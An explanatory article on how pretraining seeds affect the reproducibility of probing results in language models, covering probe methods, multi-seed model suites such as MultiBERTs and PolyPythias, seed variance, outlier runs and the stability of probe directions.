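# Pretraining seeds and the reproducibility of probing results

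## What are probes and pretraining seeds?

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they encode some property. Probing became a common way to study language models (networks that learn from large amounts of text by predicting words) in the second half of the 2010s. In a typical study, researchers feed sentences to a trained model and show that a simple classifier can predict each word's part of speech from the model's activations for that word. Researchers have also probed for grammatical relations, names of people and places, sentiment and topic.

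Most of these results come from one trained copy of a model. A random number generator, started from a number called a seed, sets the network's initial weights and shuffles its training text. Repeating the same training recipe with a different seed produces a network with different weights. A probe fitted to this second network may score differently, work best on a different layer, or start to work at a different point in training. To measure these differences, researchers need several copies of the same model trained from different seeds, and a handful of groups have trained such sets since 2021.

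### How a linear probe works

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden vector. A probe takes these vectors, also called activations, as input. BERT-Base, which Google released in 2018 and which much of the probing literature examines, has 12 layers and hidden vectors of 768 numbers.

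Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 5 of BERT-Base encodes part of speech. She takes sentences that people have already tagged by hand, with "dog" labeled as a noun and "barked" as a verb, runs them through the model, and records the layer-5 vector of every word. She then fits a classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the vectors, leaving some of the sentences out. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model's weights. The probe's held-out accuracy is the share of words in the left-out sentences that it labels correctly.

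The classifier can be very simple. In a toy model whose vectors have three numbers, the vector for "barked" might be (2, −1, 0.5). With three possible labels, a linear probe has one row of weights per label, say (0.5, 1, 0) for noun, (1, 0, 2) for verb and (0, −1, 0) for adjective. Multiplying each weight in a row by the matching number in the vector and adding the results gives a score of 0 for noun, 3 for verb and 1 for adjective. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, which gives about 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11. The probe therefore predicts "verb", which is correct. Fitting the probe means adjusting its nine weights to give the correct labels of the training words as much probability as possible.

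OntoNotes 5.0, an annotated corpus used in many probing studies, has 51 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe that predicts these tags from BERT-Base's 768-dimensional vectors needs 768 × 51 = 39,168 weights. Researchers keep the probe linear because a larger classifier could work out the part of speech itself from raw clues in the vector, and a good score would then reflect the classifier more than the network.

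*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe that takes a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers, rather than the vector from one chosen layer, and learns the layer weights together with its own weights. The paper reports macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over labels, so a rare tag counts as much as a common one. The probes are tested on seven tasks, ranging from identifying parts of speech to identifying the topic of a whole document.

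### Why accuracy alone misleads

A probe can reach high held-out accuracy for two different reasons. The network may have arranged its vectors so that nouns lie in one region and verbs in another. Or the vectors may do little more than identify the word, while the probe memorises which tag goes with it. English words mostly keep the same tag from one sentence to the next, so a probe can score well by memorising. Van der Wal and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that an ordinarily trained probe can map even random representations to the correct labels. An untrained network can therefore produce a respectable probing score.

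John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed one remedy, the control task, in 2019. The researcher gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, "dog" might always be tag 7 and "barked" always tag 31. Because the tags are random, a probe can only get them right by memorising words. The researcher fits the same kind of probe to the real tags and to the random ones, then subtracts the second accuracy from the first. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. If a probe scores 97% on real parts of speech and 95% on the random tags, the result is weak evidence that the network encodes parts of speech. The evidence would be considerably stronger if the control score were 70%. Selectivity depends on the probe's size and how much data it gets, so a comparison between two networks needs the same probe and the same training words for both.

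Elena Voita and Ivan Titov took another route in 2020 and changed the quantity being measured. Imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send them one by one, which for three equally likely labels costs log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits per word. Or she can send a probe first and let the receiver use its predictions. In the toy example the probe gave "verb" a probability of 0.84, so transmitting the right answer for "barked" then costs only −log₂ 0.84, about 0.25 bits. But she has to pay for sending the probe too. The total is the codelength:

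$$L \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)\right] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here *hᵢ* is the hidden vector of word *i*, *yᵢ* is its correct label, and θ stands for the probe's weights. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the labels once the receiver has the probe. The second is the number of bits needed to send the probe, given by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares *p*, the fitted probe's distribution over weights, with *q*, the distribution that sender and receiver agreed on before seeing any data. If a probe still works when its weights vary slightly, or can leave most of them near zero, *p* stays close to *q* and the probe takes few bits to send. A probe that has to set thousands of weights precisely to memorise words takes many bits.

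In a hypothetical example with 10,000 words and 51 possible tags, encoding the labels without a probe takes 10,000 × log₂ 51, or about 56,700 bits. Probes trained on two different networks both reach 95% accuracy, and encoding the labels with either probe takes 3,000 bits. The first probe's weights take another 4,000 bits and the second's take 20,000. The total codelengths are therefore 7,000 and 23,000 bits, so the property is much easier to extract from the first network even though the accuracies are equal.

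Van der Wal and colleagues train their probes on this quantity. (Their printed equation has a minus sign in front of the whole expression, which looks like a mistake, since minimising it would reward wrong predictions.) For *q* they choose a distribution that favours probes with few non-zero weights. They then report a codelength ratio, which is the codelength on a trained checkpoint divided by the codelength on the same model before training. A ratio near 0 means that training has made the property far easier to read out, and a ratio near 1 means that training has made little difference. The untrained network serves as a control, because whatever a probe can extract from it cannot come from the model's training.

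Accuracy, selectivity and codelength do not show whether the network uses the property when it predicts text. Each also describes the activations of a single network, so even a careful codelength measurement is just one sample if training a second network would have given a different value.

### What a pretraining seed changes

Pretraining is the long first phase in which a language model learns from a large general corpus. The pretraining seed is the number that determines the random initial weights, the random order of the training data, or both. A run is one complete pretraining from one seed, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during a run. Seed variance is the variance of a result across runs that differ only in their pretraining seed. Many papers report its square root, the standard deviation, and *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues,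 2024) uses "seed variance" to mean the standard deviation.

The initial weights are small random numbers. BERT's code draws them from a bell curve centered on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the tails cut off. They carry no information about language, but they determine where training starts. The data order determines which examples the network processes together in one step and which come early or late, but the corpus stays the same.

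In the Pythia models, a family of language models that the non-profit group EleutherAI released in 2023, the seed also affects which tokens appear together in a training sequence. Pythia's code shuffles whole documents, then joins them and cuts the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens. If one seed puts document A (1,500 tokens) just before document B (2,000 tokens), a sequence that starts with A holds all of A and the first 549 tokens of B, and the rest of B starts a new sequence. If another seed puts a 600-token document before B instead, a sequence that starts with that document holds the first 1,449 tokens of B. The two runs train on the same documents but not quite the same sequences. For this reason, van der Wal and colleagues, who trained 45 further Pythia runs, use the term "batch composition" rather than "data order".

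What a seed controls depends on the code, so "three seeds" can mean different things in different papers. Madaan and colleagues varied only the initial weights across their ten runs and kept the data order the same. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) varied both weights and data order in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, as did *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) in its additional runs. The 2026 paper studies the effects of training a model on artificial data before ordinary pretraining.

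Researchers sometimes discover late what their seed did. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the seed set the initial weights and the dropout (a technique that switches off random units during training), but the program that shuffled the data never received it, so all three runs in each comparison went through the training examples in the same order. A reader could not have learned this from "mean and standard deviation over three seeds" alone, but the appendix discloses it, calls the reported spread a lower bound on the full seed variance, and gives a one-line code fix.

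Separating the effects of data order and initial weights takes runs that change one and hold the other fixed. Such runs exist for only one Pythia size, the model with 160 million parameters. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face includes six extra runs of this model, three that differ from the original run only in data order and three that differ only in initial weights. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, the original Pythia models used 1234 as their random seed, but the collection calls them "seed 0", which can confuse anyone who tries to rebuild a run. EleutherAI also publishes the index files for seeds 0 to 9, so researchers can reconstruct which text each run saw and when.

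Two other kinds of seed appear in the same papers. After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a specific task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The fine-tuning seed controls the randomness in this training. The probe seed determines the probe's initial weights, the split of labelled words into training and held-out sets, and the order of the probe's training batches. A standard probing study has no fine-tuning seed because the network stays frozen.

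These kinds of variation are easy to confuse because each can produce an error bar. A researcher who fits five probes to the same BERT vectors and reports a mean with a small standard deviation has shown that the probe's fit is stable. But all five probes use the same pretrained network, so their agreement doesn't show whether a second network would give similar results. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky et al., 2021) separates three sources of uncertainty for fine-tuned models: the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the choice of test examples. It also introduces the Multi-Bootstrap, a resampling method that accounts for them. In a probing study, the probe seed takes the place of the fine-tuning seed.

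### Artifact and procedure

Sellam and colleagues organise their paper around the distinction between an artifact and a procedure, which most probing papers leave implicit. An artifact is a single trained model, stored as a file of weights. A procedure is the method used to produce the model, including the architecture, the training data, how the initial weights are set and the quantity that training minimises. One procedure can produce any number of artifacts.

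The sentence "BERT encodes part of speech in its middle layers" can be a claim about either. Read as a claim about the artifact, it amounts to: "In the BERT-Base checkpoint that Google released in 2018, a linear probe reads part of speech more accurately from layer 5 than from layer 11." Read as a claim about the procedure, it becomes: "Models that come out of BERT-Base's training recipe generally hold part of speech in a form that a linear probe reads more accurately from layer 5 than from layer 11." (Both sentences serve as illustrations here, whatever the true layers are.)

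The artifact claim, which is about one checkpoint, can be tested with enough held-out words, because the checkpoint is fixed and more test data can narrow the uncertainty as far as needed. Testing the procedure claim, which is about how the model is trained, takes multiple pretraining runs, because each run is one sample no matter how many words it is tested on. Papers tend to collect evidence for the artifact claim but draw conclusions about the procedure, partly because "BERT" names both the checkpoint and the procedure.

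A pretraining recipe can itself be hard to reproduce exactly. When Sellam and colleagues tried to reproduce BERT-Base, Google's exact training text was not available, so they used a later collection of books and Wikipedia articles that other researchers had gathered by the same method. They also trained on sequences of 512 tokens from the start, whereas the original used 128 tokens for 90% of training. Neither one nor two million training steps matched the original exactly, and they chose two million because it gave better models. On most language-understanding benchmarks, the original BERT scored within the range of their 25 reproductions. It beat all 25 on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same, and did worse than the reproductions on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Sellam and colleagues think that chance and the differences in set-up may both play a part. The original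 checkpoint is similar to the 25 but cannot simply count as a 26th run, and the spread across the reproductions describes the recipe that Sellam and colleagues used.

Some researchers now study a single trained model, then check whether their findings hold across other runs of the same training procedure. The main analyses in *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follow single runs of two Pythia models, with 14 and 410 million parameters, and look for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that help determine the meaning of an ambiguous word. Its appendix repeats part of the analysis on nine other runs of the 14-million-parameter model, at all 154 saved checkpoints, to test whether such heads arise at similar times and in similar places. This check requires other runs of the same model, so it is easy only when those have already been released.

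### The multi-seed suites

A multi-seed suite is a set of models trained by the same recipe from different pretraining seeds. The table covers five suites, four from the groups above and Mistral from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021). Mistral is a code base for training copies of OpenAI's GPT-2 and is unrelated to the French company of that name.

| Suite | Model and sizes | Runs per size | Checkpoints per run | Training data | Public? |
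|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs, by Sellam and colleagues | BERT-Base (12 layers, vectors of 768) | 25 | Final model for all; 28 more for five of the runs | Books and English Wikipedia | Yes |
| BERTs by Zhong and colleagues | Five BERT sizes, from 4 layers with vectors of 256 to 24 layers with vectors of 1,024 | 10 | Final model | Corpus from Li and colleagues' *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) | Yes, with the models' predictions |
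| Mistral, by Stanford CRFM | GPT-2 Small (124M parameters) and Medium (355M) | 5 | 610 | OpenWebText | Yes; only a subset of checkpoints at launch |
| PolyPythias, by van der Wal and colleagues | Pythia at 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters | 10 | 154 | The Pile, about 300 billion tokens | Yes, with the data order of each seed |
| Llama-2 runs by Madaan and colleagues | Llama-2 architecture, 7B parameters | 10 | 21 | Own mixture, 210 billion tokens per run | No |

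BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in hidden words. GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 are decoders, which predict the next token from the ones before it, as current chat models do. The suites therefore can't replace one another, and each can be used to study only some probing questions.

MultiBERTs has the most runs of a single model size of any suite in the table, so it is well suited to measuring the spread of final results. A standard deviation estimated from only a few runs is imprecise. If the results follow a bell curve, the typical error in the estimate is about a third of its value with five runs, a quarter with ten and a seventh with 25. But MultiBERTs has only one model size, and its first intermediate checkpoint comes after 20,000 steps, when the network has already processed up to 2.6 billion tokens. The release therefore doesn't record what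 a probe could have detected earlier in training.

Zhong and colleagues released BERTs in five sizes, with ten pretraining runs of each, so a researcher can compare the gap between two sizes with the gap between two runs of one size. To make 50 pretraining runs feasible, they cut the length of the training sequences from 512 tokens to 128 and doubled the number of steps. As a result, their two largest sizes score 2 to 3 percentage points below Google's originals after fine-tuning on MNLI, a test in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The order of the sizes stays the same. Researchers can use the release to study finished models, but not how the models change during training.

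Mistral has the opposite strengths, with 610 checkpoints for each of its ten runs over 400,000 training steps. The complete set takes up 22 terabytes. At launch, Stanford CRFM put only a small part online and offered the rest on request. Its later documentation, *Download Models*, links to all ten runs and explains how to fetch intermediate checkpoints from each model's page.

Some of the Mistral runs also crashed, at different points, because values inside the attention layers grew too large for the 16-bit numbers the hardware was using. The team changed how the code computes attention and got all ten runs to finish, but warned that some still show signs of "structural flaws". It left open what these flaws mean for users of the models. An unusual probe result in one Mistral run may be caused by such a flaw.

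PolyPythias, like Mistral, is public and covers seeds, sizes and training time together, but it has ten runs at each of five sizes, compared with Mistral's five runs at each of two. Each run has checkpoints before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. At each size, one run is the original Pythia model and the other nine are new. At 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4 are outliers. Their results lie far from those of the other seeds, and their training loss shows sudden spikes. Averaging over all ten runs gives different results from leaving these two out, so a paper on the 410-million-parameter models has to state which it did.

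For the 14-million and 31-million sizes, the online collection lists a base model trained on a copy of the Pile with repeated documents removed. The new runs used the standard Pile, and van der Wal and colleagues count the standard model as seed 0. Anyone who used the listed base model as the tenth seed would be comparing models that differ in training data as well as seed.

Madaan and colleagues trained the largest models by far, at 7 billion parameters each, but they haven't released the checkpoints, so nobody outside the project can probe them. They published scores on 13 standard benchmarks and no probing results. The models also had little training for their size. After 210 billion tokens, all ten still scored at about the level of guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A 13-billion-parameter model that the same group trained for longer began to do well on it only after about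 800 billion tokens.

Outside researchers can therefore use these suites to probe across seeds only in models of up to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that they used their computing budget for more seeds and more closely spaced checkpoints instead of larger models. They consider the small models a usable guide to larger ones because the trajectories of their probing measures correlate strongly across the five sizes. They could check this only between 14 and 410 million parameters, so applying it to a model with many billions is an extrapolation.

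Compute limits how many seeds researchers can pretrain. One MultiBERTs run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU v2 chips, or roughly 1,728 TPU-hours by Sellam and colleagues' estimate. All 25 runs took about 43,000. Zhong and colleagues needed about 3,840 hours on an eight-core TPU v3 for all 50 of their BERTs, most of which are smaller than BERT-Base and all of which trained on shorter sequences. Fitting a probe to a finished model takes very little compute by comparison, so almost all the compute needed to check a probing result across seeds goes into pretraining, which many groups can share by using a released suite.

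Compute still limits how many seeds researchers can train for larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports single runs for most of its comparisons, because one group of its experiments at 3 billion parameters used about 1.07 trillion tokens. It adds two more seeds only for the configuration most important to its conclusions. In that configuration, word-for-word recall of text improved in two of the three seeds and got slightly worse in the third.

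## How much do probe scores change from seed to seed?

Averaged over a test set, probe scores change little from one pretraining seed to the next, at least in models of up to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues found this by fitting the same kinds of probe to the runs at all five PolyPythias sizes. Individual answers change much more, and two runs with the same accuracy often answer the same question differently. Two of the fifty runs went wrong during training and finished well below the rest.

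### The PolyPythias probing experiment

The experiment uses seven labelled datasets. Three come from OntoNotes 5.0 and cover part of speech, named entities (18 categories, such as person or organisation) and coreference (linking a pronoun or name to what it refers to). The other four cover grammatical relations between words, semantic tags (69 categories of word meaning), the sentiment of a sentence and the topic of a document (20 topics).

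The probe reads a learned weighted sum of all the layers, so its score can stay the same across seeds even if the runs store the information in different layers. For example, one run might hold part of speech mainly in layer 3 and another mainly in layer 5. The layer weights adapt to each run, and both can reach the same score.

Van der Wal and colleagues measure each probe's macro-F1 score, its codelength ratio against the untrained model, and its subspace angle. A probe has one row of weights per label, and each row is a direction in the space of hidden vectors. The subspace angle compares a probe's directions at one checkpoint with those at the next checkpoint of the same run. It is 0 degrees if the two sets of directions span the same space and 90 if the spaces they span are orthogonal. The angle shows how fast a run is changing, but it can't show whether two runs have arrived at the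 same directions, because it never compares seeds.

Macro-F1 starts to improve around step 1,000, rises quickly until about step 10,000 and then stays level on most tasks, except in the smaller models. Larger models score higher. The codelength ratio levels off at about the same time as macro-F1. On part of speech, grammatical relations and coreference, all five model sizes end with similar ratios, while on tasks such as named entities and sentiment, the models above 100 million parameters end 5 to 10 percentage points lower. The subspace angle rises until step 1,000, stays level until step 10,000 and then falls to about 20 degrees. It also roughly follows the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, so smaller steps may explain part of the fall.

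Van der Wal and colleagues plot a shaded band of one standard deviation across seeds around each average curve, and they conclude that the training dynamics are highly consistent. They don't report the standard deviations of the probe scores as numbers in the main text or the appendix, so a researcher who wants to know whether a 2-point gap in named-entity F1 is within seed variance would have to refit the probes on the released checkpoints. The bands also combine variation from the pretraining seed with any randomness in probe fitting, because each run has its own fitted probe.

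### What the correlations measure

Van der Wal and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the subspace angle, but these measure agreement between model sizes, not between seeds.

The calculation takes one seed at a time. For each model size, it joins the scores on all seven tasks at all checkpoints into one long list, which van der Wal and colleagues call a trajectory. It then computes the Pearson correlation between the lists of every two sizes, averages over the pairs, and averages again over the seeds. Each average uses the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near 1, where correlations bunch together. (The printed formula also pairs each size with itself. That correlation is exactly 1, and its transformed value is infinite, so the actual calculation must have left those pairs out.)

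A high correlation between trajectories is compatible with large gaps at any one checkpoint. These invented macro-F1 scores show how:

| Step | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Run B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Run B leads by 5 points at step 5,000 and trails by 6 at the end, yet the correlation between the two rows is 0.99. Most of the variation in each row comes from the climb from 0.10 to about 0.7, which both runs share. Joining seven tasks into one list raises the correlation further if some tasks are harder than others for every model. A constant gap also doesn't affect Pearson correlation, so a run that scored 10 points lower than another at every checkpoint would still correlate perfectly with it.

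Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) avoid correlations for a similar reason in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They give the example of two models that ignore context and predict each word from its overall frequency, one more confidently than the other. The models' surprisals would correlate almost perfectly across words, although they assign different probabilities.

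### Same accuracy, different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues also tested the models on multiple-choice benchmarks, including the science questions of ARC (Easy) and SciQ. Apart from the two bad runs, accuracy at a given size is generally consistent across seeds. To check whether the runs also choose the same answers, they used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

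$$\kappa \;=\; \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each model picks each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa between each run and seed 0 peaks at about 0.7 around step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this peak is an artefact, because models at that stage may all default to the same wrong answer. By step 10,000 kappa has fallen to about 0.5, and it stays there until training ends.

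If two models each answer 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and pick each option equally often, *p_e* is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 625 questions. For instance, both might be right on 500 and make the same mistake on 125. Each model would then be right on 100 questions that the other gets wrong, and they would make different mistakes on the remaining 175. So 200 questions would change between right and wrong from one model to the other, even though both have 60% accuracy. Kappa would be only about 0.22 if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, so a kappa of 0.5 still means that the runs share a good deal.

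This comparison covers benchmark answers. Van der Wal and colleagues did not check whether probes fitted to different seeds assign the same labels to the same words. Macro-F1 does not measure this agreement, since two probes can both score 0.80 and mislabel different words.

The models' own predictions give closer evidence of where runs differ. Fehlauer and colleagues took five of the ten runs at each PolyPythias size and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token predictions on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The runs start out alike because an untrained network gives every token nearly the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256 they become more alike as they learn how common each token is. They then move sharply apart until about step 2,000, when they begin to use context, and after that they slowly come back together. Their average prediction error falls throughout,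 even while they move apart. The smallest models end training about as far apart as they started.

The disagreement is uneven. Runs end up close on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they finish further apart than they began. If probes follow the same pattern, scores on rare words would vary more between seeds than the overall average does, but van der Wal and colleagues did not break their probe scores down by word frequency. (The five runs that Fehlauer and colleagues used include seed 3, one of the two outliers at 410 million parameters, which probably makes runs of that size look less alike than they usually are.)

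Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared the predictions of finished models on 10,000 texts. Without the two outliers, runs of the 410-million-parameter model differ by about 0.1 bits per byte of text, while Pythia models of different sizes differ by 0.15 to 1.7 bits. Late in training, a single run changes by only 0.01 to 0.05 bits over 1,000 steps. Changing the seed therefore affects a finished model's predictions more than another 1,000 steps of training would, but less than changing the model size would.

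The three-seed comparison in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* also shows stable averages but unstable details. With ordinary pretraining alone, the average score on downstream tasks was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across the three seeds. Training first on artificial strings of matched brackets raised it by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The effect on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. A researcher with only one seed could have concluded that bracket training harms grammar or that it helps, depending on the seed.

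### Gender-bias scores

Van der Wal and colleagues report that gender bias scores vary widely across seeds, more than any other scores they report. They measured gender bias with three benchmarks. The gender-agreement part of BLiMP tests whether a model gives "Mary hurt herself" a higher probability than "Mary hurt himself". CrowS-Pairs counts how often a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a matching one without the stereotype, and Simple Co-occurrence Bias counts how often it gives a male word a higher probability than a female one in a template. The models start to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000, and at the same time they shift suddenly towards male words.

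Van der Wal and colleagues think the variation reflects unreliable benchmarks, with few or badly written test items, more than real differences in bias. That is plausible. Suppose a model has no strong preference on most pairs, and tiny differences in its weights decide each one like a coin toss. With 250 pairs, the score would then vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, even if the runs had the same overall tendency. With 10,000 pairs, the standard deviation would be half a point.

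They did not test this explanation. They could test it by splitting the pairs into two halves and scoring every run on both. If the runs that look most biased on one half also look most biased on the other, the seeds have produced models that really differ. If the ranking changes between halves, most of the variation is noise from the benchmark. In either case, a bias score from one run is weak evidence about what the training recipe generally produces.

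### The two outlier runs

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for outliers in final accuracy on the four benchmarks where all models beat guessing, which were ARC (Easy), LAMBADA, PIQA and SciQ. For each benchmark and model size, they called a run an outlier if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten seeds. Only seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters were outliers, and only those two runs had spikes in their loss, the error that training tries to reduce.

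They call the rule a heuristic and note that a formal test would need more benchmarks. Kishino and colleagues support the result with a different method. They compared the final 410-million-parameter models and found that seeds 3 and 4 were much further from the other seeds than the others were from one another. Van der Wal and colleagues identified the same two runs again using statistics of the model weights during training.

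Van der Wal and colleagues did not establish what caused the spikes in seeds 3 and 4. The Allen Institute for AI, which trains the open OLMo models, writes in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* that such instability can come from the data, the model's design or numerical errors. One proposed mechanism is that very small embeddings and activations lead to overly large weight updates.

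They also don't report the two runs' probe scores separately, so it is unclear how much the damage affected the properties their probes measure. It could have distorted the published bands for the probes, which show the mean and standard deviation, because two bad runs can shift both a lot. The benchmark plots show the median and the middle half of the runs, which two bad runs barely affect.

Two bad runs out of ten is a high rate, but ten runs are too few to estimate it precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%. The original Pythia model, which most studies use, is seed 0, one of the eight normal runs.

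### How outliers can hide each other

The two-standard-deviation rule can miss failed runs when there is more than one, because they pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the standard deviation. Statisticians call this masking. Suppose eight of ten runs reach 60% accuracy and two reach 50%. The mean is 58% and the sample standard deviation (which divides by nine) is 4.2 points, so the two failed runs are 1.9 standard deviations below the mean and the rule finds no outliers. If the two runs had reached only 20%, the mean would be 52% and the standard deviation 16.9 points, and they would still be 1.9 standard deviations below the mean.

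If *k* of *n* runs fail equally badly and the rest are identical, each failed run lies this many sample standard deviations from the mean:

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-k)(n-1)}{k\,n}}$$

With one failure in ten runs, the result is 2.85 and the rule works. With two, it is 1.90, which is too low. With five runs per size, as in Stanford CRFM's Mistral suite, even a single failed run can reach at most 1.79.

Two runs out of ten cannot both score more than two standard deviations below the mean on the same benchmark, even if their scores differ. If van der Wal and colleagues' rule flagged seeds 3 and 4 for low accuracy, it must have done so on different benchmarks.

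Van der Wal and colleagues' own results seem to include a real case of masking. In their analysis of the model weights, they list one value for each 410-million-parameter run: between 0.29 and 0.49 for the eight normal runs, −0.57 for seed 3 and −2.80 for seed 4. They call these values regression coefficients, but the regression they describe would not have one coefficient per run, and the ten values add up to zero, as standardised scores do. The values are probably predictions of each run's average accuracy, in standard deviations from the mean. If so, seed 3 is only 0.57 standard deviations below the mean and would easily pass the rule. Without seed 4, seed 3 is 2.6 standard deviations below the mean of the remaining nine runs.

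Grubbs' test, a standard check for a single outlier, has the same problem. With ten values its usual threshold is 2.29 standard deviations, so it would not flag the two runs at 50%. *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in the handbook of the US standards agency NIST, recommends other tests if more than one outlier is likely. One is the generalized extreme Studentized deviate test, which removes the most extreme value, recalculates the mean and standard deviation, and repeats this a number of times chosen in advance, even if the first round finds nothing. In the example, removing one run at 50% leaves the other 2.67 standard deviations below the new mean. The threshold for nine values is 2.22, so both runs count as outliers. NIST describes a dataset in which applying Grubbs' test one value at a time finds no outliers but the generalized test finds three.

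### Which results look safe from one seed

Some differences in probe scores are clearly larger than the variation between seeds. In PolyPythias, these include the gain in macro-F1 from an untrained to a trained model, the fast rise in macro-F1 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the lead of the largest models over the smallest. A researcher with one run that trained normally could report any of these with reasonable confidence, at least for common linguistic properties and models of similar size.

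If probe scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 2.8 points about one time in twenty. A 2-point difference between two models with one run each could then easily come from the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues give no standard deviations, so we cannot tell from the published figures whether the true one-in-twenty threshold for a given task is above or below 2.8 points.

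Results that depend on a few test items or on individual predictions seem least likely to reproduce across seeds. These include the label a probe gives a particular word, scores on rare words or rare tags, and bias measures based on a few hundred sentence pairs. A researcher with only one run can at least inspect its training loss for spikes. This check would have caught both outliers in PolyPythias.

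## Do probes find the same directions and locations in every seed?

Probes fitted to different pretraining seeds reach similar scores, but the directions they use have almost nothing in common. The depth at which they find a property is much more consistent across seeds. Individual attention heads are less predictable, because a head that does a given job appears in every run at about the same time in training but not always in the same layer. Most of the evidence comes from BERT-Base and small Pythia models.

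### Probe directions in five BERT runs

The subspace angles in PolyPythias compare each run only with itself. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) also compared different seeds in *Subspace Chronicles*, using the five MultiBERTs runs that have intermediate checkpoints. On many tasks, probes already scored close to their final level at the first checkpoint, step 20,000. So they retrained each model from its initial weights to step 40,000, saving 29 more checkpoints, nearly all from the first 20,000 steps.

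They had 29 official and 29 new checkpoints for each of five seeds, or 290 models in total. They fitted a probe for each of nine tasks to every model, 2,610 probes in total. Seven of the tasks are the ones PolyPythias later used. The other two are question answering, where the probe marks the words of a passage that answer a question, and natural language inference, where it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The probes work like those in PolyPythias.

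Macro-F1 differed only slightly between the five seeds. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues show the standard deviations as shaded bands, without giving numbers. Scores varied more on semantic tagging than on most tasks, because many of the 69 tags are rare. The question-answering probes stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, so agreement between seeds on that task means little.

To compare directions, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues take the weights of two probes, A and B, and find a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the same space as each probe's weights. They put these vectors into two matrices, *Q_A* and *Q_B*, and compute

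$$M = Q_A^{\top} Q_B, \qquad \text{angles} = \arccos\big(\text{singular values of } M\big)$$

The singular values of *M* are the cosines of the angles. There is one angle per dimension, so a single reported angle is a summary of several.

Probes fitted at the same training step but to different seeds were consistently more than 80 degrees apart. The MultiBERTs training text isn't public, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used a similar corpus for their retrained models. Each retrained model had the same initial weights as its official counterpart but saw slightly different data. Probes on these pairs were only about 60 degrees apart. That is not far from the roughly 45 degrees that a probe's directions turn from one checkpoint to the next within a single run between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Near the end of training, they turn by 5 to 20 degrees.

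Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that a model's starting point affects these subspaces more than small differences in training data do. But a new MultiBERTs seed also changes the order of the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the initial weights.

### Why the directions are arbitrary

Nothing in training fixes which direction carries a property. Shifting every number in a trained network's hidden vectors one place to the right, with the last number moving to the front, and rearranging the weights in every layer to match leaves the network's output exactly the same for every text. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, name this symmetry as one reason why retrained copies of a model are hard to compare.

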